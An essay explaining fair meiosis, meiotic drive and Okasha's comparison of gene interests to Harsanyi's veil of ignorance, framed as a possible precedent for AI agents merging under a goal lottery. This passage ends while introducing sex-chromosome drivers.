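# Fair meiosis, meiotic drive and the parliament of genes, and whether they are a precedent for goal lotteries among merging AI agents

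## Genes, gametes and the Mendelian lottery

When animals, plants and fungi reproduce sexually, a parent passes on only half of its genes. It typically carries two copies of each gene, one from each of its own parents, and every egg, sperm or spore it makes receives one of the two. Nearly everywhere biologists have looked, each copy has an equal chance of being passed on. They call this fair meiosis, after the type of cell division that produces eggs, sperm and spores. A minority of genes get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, which is called meiotic drive. Other genes in the same organism tend to evolve ways of stopping them. The biologist Egbert Leigh called those other genes, usually the great majority, the "parliament of genes".

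Two AI agents with incompatible goals could also settle their conflict by merging into a single agent and letting a fair random draw decide which goal it pursues. Genes have shared bodies under a roughly similar arrangement for hundreds of millions of years, so fair meiosis looks like a possible precedent for such a goal lottery. Whether it is one depends on how the biological draw works and what keeps it fair.

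### How a cell makes its gametes

A chromosome is a long DNA molecule, packaged with proteins, that carries many genes in a fixed order. Human body cells hold 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, with one member of each pair from the mother and one from the father. Both members carry the same genes in the same places, except for the X and Y chromosomes in males. A gene's place on the chromosome is its locus (plural loci), and the different versions of a gene are called alleles. In pea plants, for instance, one gene has an allele P for purple flowers and an allele p for white ones. A plant with one of each (Pp) is a heterozygote, and a plant with two copies of the same allele (PP or pp) is a homozygote.

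A gamete is an egg or a sperm. It has one chromosome from each pair, so when two gametes fuse, the offspring has pairs again. Biologists often use a separate word for the spores of fungi, but the arithmetic of inheritance is the same, so "gamete" can cover spores too.

Meiosis begins with the cell duplicating every chromosome. The two copies of each chromosome, called sister strands, stay attached. A Pp cell now has four copies of the flower-colour locus: P, P, p and p.

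Next the two members of each pair line up side by side and swap matching stretches of DNA. Because of this crossing over, the chromosome that a parent hands on is usually a patchwork of the two that the parent received. Carioscia, Biddanda and colleagues (2026), in *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination and aneuploidy*, traced crossovers in 46,861 embryos from fertility clinics that had the normal number of chromosomes. On average, 49.3 crossovers per embryo came from the mother's meiosis and 32.0 from the father's. Crossovers also help hold each pair together until the cell is ready to divide, along with the proteins that tie sister strands to each other. The process often fails. In the full set of 139,416 embryos, 29.8% had at least one chromosome too many or too few, and about nine in ten of those errors involved the mother's chromosomes.

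Two divisions follow. The first sends the members of each chromosome pair to opposite cells, and the second separates the sister strands, producing four cells with one copy of every chromosome each. If no crossover occurs between the flower-colour locus and the centromere, where the cell's machinery grips the chromosome, the first division puts both copies of P in one cell and both copies of p in the other. If one crossover occurs there, each of the two cells gets a P and a p, and the second division separates them. Either way, two of the four final cells carry P and two carry p.

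In male animals all four products normally become sperm, and in many fungi all four become spores. A male heterozygote's alleles therefore split exactly two and two, and chance then affects which sperm reaches the egg. Female animals and plants keep only one product of the four. Friocourt, Perrin and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing Mendel’s First Law*, describe the process in mammals. The first division pushes half of the chromosomes out into a tiny cell called a polar body, the second pushes out half of what is left, and one chromosome set remains in the egg. The fairness of this draw depends on which way the chromosomes happen to face when the cell divides. In women the process takes decades. Pairing and crossing over happen before birth, the first division happens at ovulation, and the second happens only after fertilization.

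### Mendel's laws as a lottery

Gregor Mendel worked out the rules in the mid-1800s from crosses between pea plants, before anyone knew that chromosomes carry genes. Under his first law, the law of segregation, the two alleles of a heterozygote go to different gametes, so each gamete has a 50% chance of carrying each one. If two Pp plants cross, a quarter of the offspring should be PP, half Pp and a quarter pp. Since one P is enough to make a flower purple, the expected ratio is three purple-flowered plants to one white-flowered plant.

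Strome, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clarifying Mendelian vs non-Mendelian inheritance* that we should judge whether inheritance obeys Mendel's laws by the alleles that offspring receive, never by how the offspring look. One of their examples is a mouse allele that makes the fur yellow when a mouse has one copy and kills the embryo when it has two. If two yellow mice are crossed, the embryos follow the expected ratio of one to two to one, but the quarter with two copies die before birth, leaving two yellow mice for every one of another colour. The survivors are a biased sample of a fair draw, which is a problem for anyone who tries to measure the fairness of meiosis from living offspring.

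Mendel's second law, independent assortment, applies to two loci at once. In a pea plant heterozygous for both height (T or t) and pod colour (G or g), with the two loci on different chromosomes, the draw at one locus has no effect on the draw at the other, so the gametes TG, Tg, tG and tg each make up a quarter of the total. A human gamete results from 23 such independent draws, which give about 8.4 million combinations even before crossing over.

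Loci on the same chromosome, by contrast, are inherited together unless a crossover separates them. The recombination fraction, r, is the proportion of gametes that carry a new combination of the parent's alleles at two loci. If one chromosome carries A and B, its partner carries a and b, and r is 0.1, then 45% of gametes are AB, 45% are ab, 5% are Ab and 5% are aB. Half of the gametes still carry A, so linkage violates Mendel's second law but not his first.

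The value of r runs from 0, for loci that always travel together, to 1/2, for loci that assort independently. It never goes above 1/2, because a second crossover between the two loci undoes the effect of the first. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, uses a formula for this that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1919:

r = (1 − e^(−2l)) / 2

Here l is the average number of crossovers between the two loci per gamete, and the formula assumes that crossovers occur independently. When l is 0.1, r is about 0.09. When l is 2, r is 0.49, so the loci are practically unlinked even though they share a chromosome.

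A fair draw is equal ex ante (before the draw) but unequal ex post (after it). If two brothers toss a coin for an inherited violin, each has a 50% chance before the toss, but afterwards one has the violin and the other has nothing. Selling the violin and splitting the money would be equal in both senses. Similarly, when a heterozygote has a single offspring, each of its two alleles has a 50% chance of being passed on, but only one is. The inequality shrinks as the number of offspring grows. Among a thousand offspring, each allele will almost always be passed to between 46% and 54%.

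### How fair the draw is in humans

The best direct measurement in people comes from sperm. In *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022) analysed existing DNA sequences from 41,189 individual sperm from 25 men, with between 969 and 3,377 sperm from each. The sequences covered only about 1% of each sperm's genome, and the team inferred the rest. They could do this because all of one man's sperm carry pieces of the same two versions of each chromosome, with only a crossover or two to break them up. Scattered readings along a chromosome are therefore usually enough to tell which version a sperm has at the points in between. On simulated data much like the real data, 99.96% of the inferred alleles were correct.

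For every locus at which a man was heterozygous, the team then counted how many of his sperm carried each allele and tested whether the split was further from even than chance would explain. Testing so many loci in 25 men would produce some lopsided splits by luck, so the team accepted only results that chance would yield less than once in about 5.6 million tests. No locus in any man met that standard. The strongest signal, near the end of chromosome 2 in one donor, was an allele carried by 56.2% of 1,571 sperm.

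They also compared sperm in pairs. If an allele gets into a fraction k of a man's sperm, two of his sperm match at that locus with probability k² + (1 − k)², which is one half when k is one half and higher otherwise. The average across all pairs was 0.499996, which is very close to one half, but the measure is not sensitive to small biases. Even if one allele at every locus got into 51% of sperm, the average would be only 0.5002.

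With 1,711 sperm from one man, the number Carioscia and colleagues took as typical, the locus-by-locus scan would have detected an allele carried by 58% of them about 91% of the time, and one carried by 57% about 68% of the time. With 950 sperm, the chance of detecting even a 60% share was 84%. The scan would almost certainly have missed an allele with a 52% share. The t-haplotype, the best-known driver in house mice, reaches 90% to 100% of a heterozygous male's offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). The scan would easily have found a human driver that strong if one of the 25 men had carried it.

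That proviso matters because a sample of 25 men will miss most rare alleles. The team also had to leave out highly repetitive DNA, including the DNA around centromeres, where biologists have found drivers in other species. Sperm data can't show whether alleles are transmitted fairly through eggs. Only one of the four products of female meiosis becomes an egg, which gives an allele its most direct opportunity to be passed on more than half the time.

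Family studies cover both sexes but include only children who were born. One reported that siblings share 50.43% of their alleles instead of the expected 50%, with no single locus responsible. Differences in survival, as with the yellow mice, could produce that excess as easily as biased transmission could. Genotyping errors also account for many of the apparent exceptions to Mendel's first law in humans. In *A systematic review and critical analysis of the evidence*, Dai and Costain (2026) examined 96 studies of 42 human variants, genes or loci and found the evidence for biased transmission preliminary or conflicting.

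The most striking recent candidate is a family from Utah. *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* (Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) avoided genotyping errors by using only the recorded sex of 76,445 people in pedigrees that go back to the 1700s. Overall, 50.2% were male. In one male line, men who had inherited the same Y chromosome over seven generations had 60 sons among 89 children. The excess remained significant after correction for the thousands of lines tested (p = 0.025), and a comparison with randomly shuffled pedigrees gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, depending on the measure. A Y chromosome that gets into more than half of the working sperm would explain it. But this is one family, the most extreme in a very large set, and nobody has examined its members' sperm or DNA, so the finding is worth following up but not yet confirmed.

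### Why a fair draw needs explaining

Biologists often write that a gene has an "interest" in some outcome, which is shorthand for saying that natural selection would favour an allele at that gene's locus that brought the outcome about. For example, an allele that helped a mouse escape from owls would become more common over the generations, because mice with it would leave more young. That holds at almost any locus in the mouse, so almost all of its genes have an interest in its escaping. As long as meiosis is fair, selection tends to favour the same outcomes at every locus in a body, and in this sense an equal chance of entering a gamete aligns the genes' interests.

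Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, connects the word to a wider habit in evolutionary biology of treating genes as if they were rational agents, which the philosopher Elliott Sober called the "heuristic of personification". Okasha thinks the habit is valuable for some purposes and notes that others have doubted its legitimacy. It can also mislead. When Veller calculated the effect by counting gene copies, stronger drive shifted the balance of resistance towards unlinked genes. Reasoning from the genes' interests, one might instead expect more of the resistance to come from genes close to the driver on the same chromosome, since the driver can shut those out of gametes too.

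An allele can also spread by biasing the draw itself. Suppose a new allele gets into 51% of a heterozygote's gametes and has no other effect. While it is rare, nearly all of its copies are in heterozygotes, so in a population of steady size the number of copies grows by about 2% each generation (2 × 0.51 = 1.02). It doubles roughly every 35 generations, even though the allele does the organism no good. An allele can spread even if it does its carriers some harm, provided its advantage in the draw is big enough. Selection at every locus can therefore favor alleles that bias the draw, yet Veller points out that the draw is fair at most loci in most of the sexual species that biologists have studied.

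One response is that the fairness is partly an illusion. In 1982 the biologist Graham Bell raised the possibility that drivers, the alleles that bias the draw, nearly always win, that most genomes are now full of them, and that the ratios look Mendelian only because the two chromosomes of a pair carry equally strong drivers. A milder version of the worry is hard to dismiss, because an unfair draw is visible only in heterozygotes, and none remain once a driver has reached fixation, meaning that it has replaced every other version of the gene in the population. Presgraves and colleagues add that drive is also easy to miss when it is weak or when another gene suppresses it, and they expect it to turn out more common than biologists have supposed. Researchers found some drivers only when they crossed two populations and an allele that had looked ordinary in one of them turned up in far more than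 half of the offspring.

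## How an equal chance aligns the interests of genes

Leigh pointed out in 1971 that fair meiosis aligns the interests of an organism's genes, and biologists now take this for granted. Okasha, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, set out to make the claim precise. His model treats the two alleles of a heterozygote as a society and the organism's total output of gametes as that society's good.

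### Three rankings of the same outcomes

Suppose that a heterozygote Aa leaves two, one or no successful gametes (ones that go on to form offspring). Order matters in Okasha's scheme, so Aa, where the first gamete carries A and the second carries a, is a different output from aA. There are therefore seven possible outputs.

| Output | Copies of A | Copies of a | Gametes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
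| AA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Aa or aA | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| aa | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs rank differently in each column. By copies of A, AA is best. Aa, aA and the single gamete A tie for second, and aa is as bad as leaving nothing. By copies of a, aa is best and AA is as bad as leaving nothing. The organism's fitness is its total number of gametes, so for the organism the four outputs with two gametes tie for first, whichever alleles they carry.

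The rankings conflict over the number of gametes as well as their contents. Okasha's own version of the model allows up to three gametes, and in it allele A ranks Aa above aaa. If A could bring about Aa, the organism would produce two gametes instead of three.

Okasha also writes that alleles "prefer" one output to another. Like "interest", the word is shorthand for what natural selection would favour. An allele's ranking of the outputs follows from the number of its copies in each. Decision theorists normally work in the other direction, starting from a person's preferences and constructing numbers to represent them.

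The conflict between A and a hardly involves the rest of the genome. An allele on another chromosome gets into half of the gametes on average, whether those gametes carry A or a, so its interests match the organism's exactly. An unfair draw at the A/a locus affects that allele only if it also reduces the number of gametes.

### With a fair draw, only the total matters

Now suppose that a fair draw fills each gamete and that the alleles can affect only how many gametes there are. If the organism leaves two, the outputs AA, Aa, aA and aa each have a probability of 1/4. The expected number of copies of A is

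(1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 1

and the expected number of copies of a is also 1. If the organism leaves one gamete, each allele expects half a copy. Two gametes are therefore better than one for A, for a and for the organism, and by the same reckoning three are better than two. The conflict has gone. The only way left for an allele to raise its expected number of copies is to raise the organism's total output, which raises the other allele's expected number just as much.

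The interests of an allele and its organism conflict again as soon as the allele can bias the draw. If A could get into three quarters of the gametes, two gametes would carry an average of 1.5 copies of it, as many as three would under a fair draw. A would therefore gain from the bias as long as the organism lost less than a third of its gametes as a result.

*Randomization and the alignment of biological interests* (Martens 2013), a reply to Okasha, argues that the draw need not be fair. A stable alignment is possible even with a strong bias towards one allele, as long as the alleles have no control over the result. Suppose the draw favours *A* over *a* by three to one, and neither allele can change those odds. The expected number of copies of *A* is then 1.5 from two gametes and 0.75 from one, while for *a* it is 0.5 and 0.25. Both alleles still do better when the organism leaves more gametes.

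Martens seems to be right about the rankings, but under a fixed bias A would gain on a in every generation without benefiting the organism, and the "society" would soon have only one kind of member. Martens's condition is also demanding. When biologists find a biased draw, the cause is usually the allele that benefits from it, often helped by a close neighbour on the same chromosome, and the condition excludes exactly that kind of control. A fair draw has the advantage that neither allele gains on the other before the result is known.

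The calculation so far assumes that averages are the right thing to compare. For people they often aren't, since someone might well take a sure million over an even chance of two million or nothing. Okasha defends using averages for genes on the grounds that natural selection itself works on them when the population is very large and each organism's luck is independent of the others'.

He illustrates the second condition with a genotype whose members leave either one or three offspring, with equal probability. If each organism has its own coin, about half of them leave one and half leave three in every generation. Ignoring sex, the genotype doubles each generation, matching its average of two. But if one coin decides for all of them, as the weather might, the genotype multiplies by one in some generations and by three in others. Its long-run growth factor is then the square root of three,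 or about 1.73 per generation. A rival that always left 1.9 offspring would overtake it despite having a lower average.

Meiosis meets this condition. If one Aa mouse has passed on A twice, the chance that any other Aa mouse will pass on A stays the same. The number of gametes passed on can fail the condition, since a hard winter can reduce every mouse's output at once. Okasha limits his claim to lotteries in which that number is certain and only the alleles vary.

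### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls made the phrase "veil of ignorance" famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic arrangements of a society without knowing which member they would be, and argued that they would pick the arrangement under which the worst-off do best, a rule called maximin.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953 and 1955, and reached a different answer. Harsanyi's impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming anyone in the society, and treats the choice between arrangements as a choice between gambles. In the mature version, the observer also takes on the tastes of whoever they become. Mongin (2001) points out in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that in an earlier sketch by the economist William Vickrey, the observer was uncertain only about what income they would have.

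The observer needs a scale of utility to rank gambles, and can build one from a person's choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give an example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. If you like bananas most and coconuts least, and you are indifferent between a strawberry for certain and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then the strawberry's utility is exactly halfway between the other two. Economists call numbers built this way von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the value of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

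A hypothetical village of two people, Ada and Ben, can afford either a swimming pool or a library. Harsanyi's observer values being Ada with the pool at 9, being Ben with the pool at 0, and being either of them with the library at 4. An even chance of being Ada or Ben is therefore worth 4.5 with the pool and 4 with the library, so the observer chooses the pool. Under Rawls's rule, the village would get the library, because Ben is badly off without it.

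Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem generalizes the first of these verdicts. It assumes that everyone, including the observer, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that society should rank its options as the observer would. It also assumes what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, which is that when the observer imagines being Ada for certain, the observer ranks gambles just as Ada does. The observer's value for the library, with an even chance of being Ada or Ben, is half the value of being Ada there plus half the value of being Ben there. By the principle of acceptance, those two values are valid utilities for Ada and Ben. So society should rank its options by average utility, and Harsanyi concluded that impartiality leads to utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being.

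The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem establishes nothing about well-being. Utilities of this kind only record someone's choices between gambles, and the record would be just as accurate if we replaced every number by its square root and adjusted the rule for combining them. Suppose that Ada's and Ben's actual well-being is the square root of their utility. The pool then gives them 3 and 0 and the library gives them 2 each, so the library produces more total well-being even though the observer would choose the pool. In this case, Ada and Ben would be willing to gamble their well-being at poor odds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if people are cautious instead, adding up their utilities gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, which is a rival doctrine called prioritarianism.

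John Weymark, another economist, sharpened the objection in 1991. Harsanyi has to compare one person's utility with another's, but each person's own choices provide no common scale. Weymark showed that the theorem can be rescued by starting from well-being itself, if well-being can be measured and compared between people and if the well-being value of a gamble is the average of what its prizes would give. He thought all of this controversial and the last assumption especially hard to defend.

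The assumption of equal chances also has critics. Mongin separates two steps, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal probabilities, and finds the second easy to attack, since not knowing who you will be is different from knowing that the odds are even. *The ignorant observer*, a later extension of the theorem, represents ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities of being each person. Under its most restrictive conditions, the observer arrives at a mixture of Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's, so impartiality alone can't decide between them. Mongin adds that different observers might compare Ada's position with Ben's differently, and each would then have their own utilitarian formula.

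Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that the older utilitarians never settled what quantity "well-being" refers to. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to define it by the scale that gambles provide, and Sen's objection is mostly about words. Harsanyi took a similar view, describing Sen's refusal to call the numbers a measure of welfare as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

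### Why the objections do not reach genes

Okasha thinks that Sen and Weymark were right about Harsanyi's original argument, but that their objections lose their force when alleles replace people. He starts from Weymark's repaired version of the theorem and replaces well-being with fitness, the number of copies an allele leaves in the next generation. Biologists use fitness to compare alleles, so the question of whether two copies of A are worth as much as two copies of a does not arise. The assumption that Weymark found hardest to defend, that a gamble is worth the average of its prizes, is also justified here, because in a large population with independent draws, selection favours whichever allele has the higher expected number of copies.

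The equal chance is not a problem for genes either, because it is a measured frequency, whereas in the human case it is a disputed way of representing ignorance. Sperm counts by Carioscia and colleagues are direct evidence for the genetic frequency.

Okasha's Proposition 1 then ties the two veils together. Take any output with N gametes, of which k carry A and the other N − k carry a. Harsanyi's observer would hold this output fixed and be uncertain about identity, with an even chance of being allele A or allele a. The output is therefore worth

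½k + ½(N − k) = N/2

to the observer. For an allele under fair meiosis, the identity is fixed and the output is uncertain. A fair draw of N gametes can produce 2^N sequences of A and a, all equally likely, and the number of sequences with exactly z copies of A is the binomial coefficient C(N, z). The expected number of copies of A is therefore

(1/2^N) × Σ z C(N, z) = N/2

where the sum runs over z from 0 to N. It comes to N/2 because each of the N gametes contributes half a copy on average. The same holds for a. So the impartial observer's ranking of the outputs and each allele's ranking under fair meiosis are identical, and both put the outputs in order of the total number of gametes, as the organism's own ranking does.

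The outputs Aa and aa show what the veil does. By a simple count of copies, A does better from Aa. But the same fair draw produces both outputs, along with AA and aA, and if A can't influence which one comes up, only the draw as a whole is left to evaluate. A's expected number of copies from that draw is 1, whether the output is Aa or aa. The observer also values both outputs at 1, but by averaging the copies of A and a, which number 1 and 1 in Aa and 0 and 2 in aa.

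I̲t is a neat result, though a modest one.

If we measure everything in copies, the organism's total is by definition the sum of its alleles' shares, so averaging over the alleles must give half the total. Mongin said Weymark's version was less a theorem than a routine application of decision theory, and the same is true here. The substantive claims are biological, namely that selection follows the expected number of copies and that the draw is fair and mostly beyond the alleles' influence. Harsanyi wanted to show how a society ought to choose, whereas Okasha's claim that genes "behave like utilitarian agents" only describes what selection favours.

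### One coin or many

Fair meiosis amounts to tossing a separate coin for each gamete, but Okasha noticed that the alignment of interests doesn't require this. He calls a lottery over outputs symmetric if swapping A and a throughout leaves the lottery unchanged. Any symmetric lottery gives both alleles the same expected number of copies, half the total. A symmetric lottery is meiotically fair if the draw for each gamete is also independent of the others, and many symmetric lotteries don't meet this condition.

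An organism could, for instance, toss one coin for its whole output. Two gametes would then be AA or aa with equal probability. Allele A would leave two copies or none, and its expected number would be 1, as with two coins. The organism could also guarantee an even split by making Aa or aA with equal probability. Each allele would then leave exactly one copy, so the outcomes would be equal as well as the chances. In all these arrangements, if an allele can't affect the draw, its expected number of copies rises only when the organism's total output rises.

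Okasha says he does not know why evolution uses many coins. A separate coin for each gamete may just be the simplest way to make the draw symmetric, or independence may have some advantage that the comparison with Harsanyi doesn't capture.

The mechanics of meiosis give some support to the idea that separate coins are simplest. Every egg comes from its own cell with its own draw, and in women those draws can happen decades apart, so a single coin would need some way of making them all agree. In males, the draws aren't perfectly independent. The four sperm from one cell include exactly two with A, so if one of them carries A, each of the other three has only a one in three chance of carrying it too. This hardly matters, because a male makes sperm from an enormous number of cells, and two that fertilize eggs will rarely come from the same one. But the imperfection does suggest that independence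 is at least partly a by-product of how cells divide.

Many coins also have plausible advantages. If one toss settled every locus for all of a mother's eggs, the eggs would be genetically identical, and she would lose the variety among offspring that many biologists regard as a main benefit of sex. If a single toss came early in life and allele a lost, the copies of a in that body could no longer be passed on, so selection would no longer act against a variant of a that did harm after losing. With a new toss for each gamete, either allele could still be passed on for as long as the organism can reproduce. Okasha makes neither suggestion, and neither shows that selection actually favored many coins over one.

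### Ridley's version

The biologist Mark Ridley compared genes with people behind a veil of ignorance in *Mendel's Demon* (2000), before Okasha did. Okasha credits the book with inspiring his own analysis but disagrees with it on two points.

Ridley considers only Rawls, but Okasha thinks Harsanyi is the better match. Rawls's maximin rule can rank genetic outcomes wrongly. It would rank the output Aa, in which the worse-off allele has one copy, above a thousand gametes that all carry A, in which the worse-off allele has none, but selection on the organism favours the thousand gametes.

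The other disagreement is over where the veil is. Meiosis randomizes twice. Segregation determines which of two alleles goes into a gamete, and recombination determines which alleles at other loci go with it. Ridley finds the closest parallel to Rawls in recombination. If crossing over keeps reshuffling the chromosomes, no allele reliably travels with any particular partner, so it is hard to keep together a cabal, a small group of genes that gain together from a biased draw. This is a real obstacle to drive, since most known drivers consist of at least two closely linked genes. Ridley was building on Haig and Grafen's *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* (1991), which argued that selection favours extra crossing over because it breaks up such groups.

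Okasha replies that this is the wrong kind of ignorance. Rawls's chooser and Harsanyi's observer don't know who they will be, and whether they know what their neighbours will be like makes no difference to the argument. Segregation creates the right kind of ignorance, because it leaves open whether a given allele will be in the gamete at all. Okasha traces the disagreement to the distinction biologists make between proximate explanations of how a feature works and ultimate explanations of why selection favoured it. Recombination helps explain how meiosis stays fair, but the alignment of interests, not recombination, explains what the organism gains from that fairness.

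He grants Ridley one case, also from Haig and Grafen, in which recombination does make an allele's own fate uncertain. In this case, an allele makes its gamete kill the sister gamete, the other product of the same second division. If no crossover has occurred between the allele's locus and the centromere, the sister carries the same allele, and the killer destroys a copy of itself. If a crossover has occurred, the sister carries the rival allele. *Games in tetrads* describes the effect as uncertainty about whether the two alleles separate at the first or second division. In Okasha's summary, a sister killer is as likely to harm itself as to help itself, so it gains nothing on average.

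Okasha is more convincing about which process resembles Rawls's thought experiment. Ridley's emphasis matters more for whether the arrangement lasts. Rawls and Harsanyi could stipulate that the chooser doesn't know, but selection favours genes that get round their ignorance. The biologist W. D. Hamilton similarly predicted that animals would evolve ever finer ways of telling close relatives from distant ones, because genes that made them choosy about whom to help would spread. *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (2013), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann see many cases in which animals never get this information and the lack of it favours cooperation. Their paper, *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013), lists reduced conflict from meiotic drive among the benefits. The organism and most of its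 genes gain from this, but an allele that can escape the draw may still spread.

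## When a gene that cheats can spread

An allele that biases the draw can spread even if it harms its carriers, and a short calculation gives the limit on that harm.

### The break-even cost

Suppose a driver D has just appeared at a locus where every other copy is the ordinary allele d. While D is rare, nearly all of its copies are in Dd heterozygotes, because a carrier almost never mates with another carrier. An ordinary dd organism leaves some number N of successful gametes, so each of its two copies of d leaves N/2. A heterozygote loses a fraction c of that output and leaves (1 − c)N gametes, and D is in (1 + δ)/2 of them. One copy of D therefore leaves

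(1 − c)N × (1 + δ)/2

copies in the next generation. Dividing by N/2, the number that an ordinary copy leaves, gives (1 − c)(1 + δ). D becomes more common if this figure is above 1 and dwindles if it is below 1.

A driver can therefore spread if its carriers lose less than a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of their offspring. For a driver that gets into 51% of a heterozygote's gametes (δ = 0.02), that limit is just under 2%. For one that gets into all of them (δ = 1), it is half. But most drivers work in only one sex, and Veller points out that their δ, averaged over males and females, can't be more than 1/2. So a driver that gets into all of a male's working sperm but only half of a female's eggs will spread only if its carriers, male and female, lose less than a third of their offspring.

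Destroying gametes hinders a driver's spread only to the extent that it leaves the carrier with fewer offspring. A driver that destroys half of a male's sperm may hardly reduce the number of young he fathers, if the other half is enough to fertilize his mates' eggs.

### A driver that goes all the way

The condition applies only while the driver is rare. In an example from Okasha, organisms with the genotype aa leave 10 successful gametes, Aa organisms leave 9, and AA organisms leave 8. Of the nine from a heterozygote, six carry A and three carry a. A's share is two thirds, so δ is 1/3, and the cost c is 0.1. Since 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2, A gains 20% per generation while it is rare.

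Now let A have any frequency p, and let a have frequency q, where p + q = 1. If organisms mate at random, a given copy of A shares its body with another A with probability p and with an a with probability q. In the first case the two copies split eight gametes and leave four each. In the second case A leaves six. So the average copy of A leaves

4p + 6q

gametes. By the same reasoning, a copy of a leaves three gametes when it is paired with A and five when it is paired with another a, for an average of

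3p + 5q

The difference is p + q, which is always 1. A copy of A therefore leaves one more gamete than a copy of a, however common A has become, and A goes to fixation. Starting from one copy in a thousand, A would take roughly 35 generations to reach half of all copies and about 60 to reach 99.9%. The average organism leaves 10 − 2p gametes, so output falls from 10 to 8 as A spreads, and every organism ends up a fifth less fertile than its ancestors were.

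Okasha wrongly states in a footnote that this population settles at a stable mix, with A at about 0.45 and a at about 0.55. Heterozygotes make up 2pq of the population under random mating, but he leaves out the factor of 2, which gives a false equilibrium at p = 4/9. The error doesn't damage his argument that a driver can spread while it harms its host, because fixation is an even stronger example of this.

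### A driver that stops partway

Okasha is right that some drivers settle at a mix. This happens if the cost falls mainly on organisms with two copies of the driver. Suppose AA organisms left only four gametes instead of eight, and nothing else in the example changed. A copy of A would then leave 2p + 6q gametes, and a copy of a would still leave 3p + 5q. A does better while it is rare and worse once it is common, and the two do equally well when each makes up half the copies.

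Veller uses a simple version of this case, in which only DD homozygotes suffer. Their fitness is 1 − s, while that of Dd and dd organisms is 1. If we count an ordinary copy's output in a dd organism as 1, a copy of D leaves 1 − s when it is paired with another D and 1 + δ when it is paired with d. A copy of d leaves 1 − δ when paired with D and 1 when paired with d. Weighting these by p and q and subtracting, the driver's lead over d is

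δ − ps

The lead shrinks as the driver becomes more common, because more of its copies end up in homozygotes. It reaches zero at

p = δ/s

and the population stays there, since D declines if it rises above this frequency and recovers if it falls below. If s is no bigger than δ, the lead lasts all the way to fixation. A fraction p² of organisms are DD and each loses s, so mean fitness at the balance is 1 − p²s. For example, if DD homozygotes lose a tenth of their fitness (s = 0.1) and the driver gets into 52.5% of a heterozygote's gametes (δ = 0.05), the driver settles at a frequency of 0.5. A quarter of the population is then DD, and mean fitness is 0.975.

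Substituting δ/s for p gives a population loss of δ²/s, which shrinks as s grows. So of two equally strong drivers, the one that harms homozygotes more harms the population less, because it stops spreading at a lower frequency. The results for δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| Fitness lost by DD homozygotes (s) | Driver's final frequency | Average fitness lost by the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 (fixation) | 5% |
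| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| 1 (they die or are sterile) | 0.05 | 0.25% |

### What becomes of drivers

Many new drivers disappear before they can spread. Presgraves and colleagues note that chance can eliminate a new driver, like any other rare mutation. According to a rule of thumb from Haldane, which Veller applies to suppressors, a new allele's probability of escaping this early loss is about twice its advantage. If a driver has a 2% advantage and doesn't reduce its carriers' fitness, about 96 out of 100 such mutations would vanish.

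Presgraves and colleagues sort the surviving drivers into three classes. Balanced drivers stay at an intermediate frequency, where their advantage in the draw and the harm they do cancel out. Suppressed drivers are still present in some members of the population but no longer bias the draw, because other genes silenced them or the rival chromosomes became resistant before the drivers reached fixation. Fixed drivers either have no rivals left to drive against or have since been silenced by a suppressor.

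Once a driver is fixed, selection no longer weeds out mutations that break it, so it will decay unless a change gives it a new way to bias the draw. Occasionally a fixed driver's bias reappears. In the fungus *Podospora anserina*, a driver that had probably reached fixation is now missing from 13.4% of strains because of a later deletion, and crosses between strains with and without it show the bias again.

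Only the balanced drivers are easy to find, and biologists found the conspicuous ones first. Some skewed the ratio of sons to daughters, some killed fungal spores in a pattern visible under a microscope, and some lay close to a gene with a visible effect, so that too many offspring showed the trait. A driver on an ordinary chromosome with no such gene nearby would probably go unnoticed.

The sample is also biased towards harmful drivers. As Okasha points out, a driver that stays at an intermediate frequency must be harming its carriers, or it would have gone to fixation. A harmless driver that gets into 75% of a heterozygote's gametes would go from a frequency of 0.1% to 99.9% in under 30 generations. In fruit flies that takes a couple of years, and someone would have to be running the right crosses during that time to detect it.

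Even a well-established driver can decline if conditions make it more harmful to its carriers. The t-haplotype of house mice is a very strong driver, but carrier males' sperm compete poorly against other males' sperm. In laboratory tests, carriers competing against ordinary males sired only 11.3% of the young. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* followed a population founded in 2002 by 12 mice, four of them carriers. If each female had mated with one male, 66% of newborns should have carried the t-haplotype. Only 11.8% of the 3,126 newborns did, and the frequency had been falling since the population was founded.

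The model in that study predicts that the t-haplotype will disappear from a population if more than about 58% of females mate with several males, and an estimated 60.9% did in this population. The uncertainty on the threshold runs from 52% to 74%, so eventual loss is plausible but not certain. In the invasion condition, c depends on the population as well as the driver, so the same allele can spread where females mate once and decline where they mate often.

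### Drivers on the sex chromosomes

In mammals and most flies, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so a father's sperm determines the sex of his offspring. A driver on his X or Y therefore changes the sex ratio of his offspring as well as its own share of the gametes.

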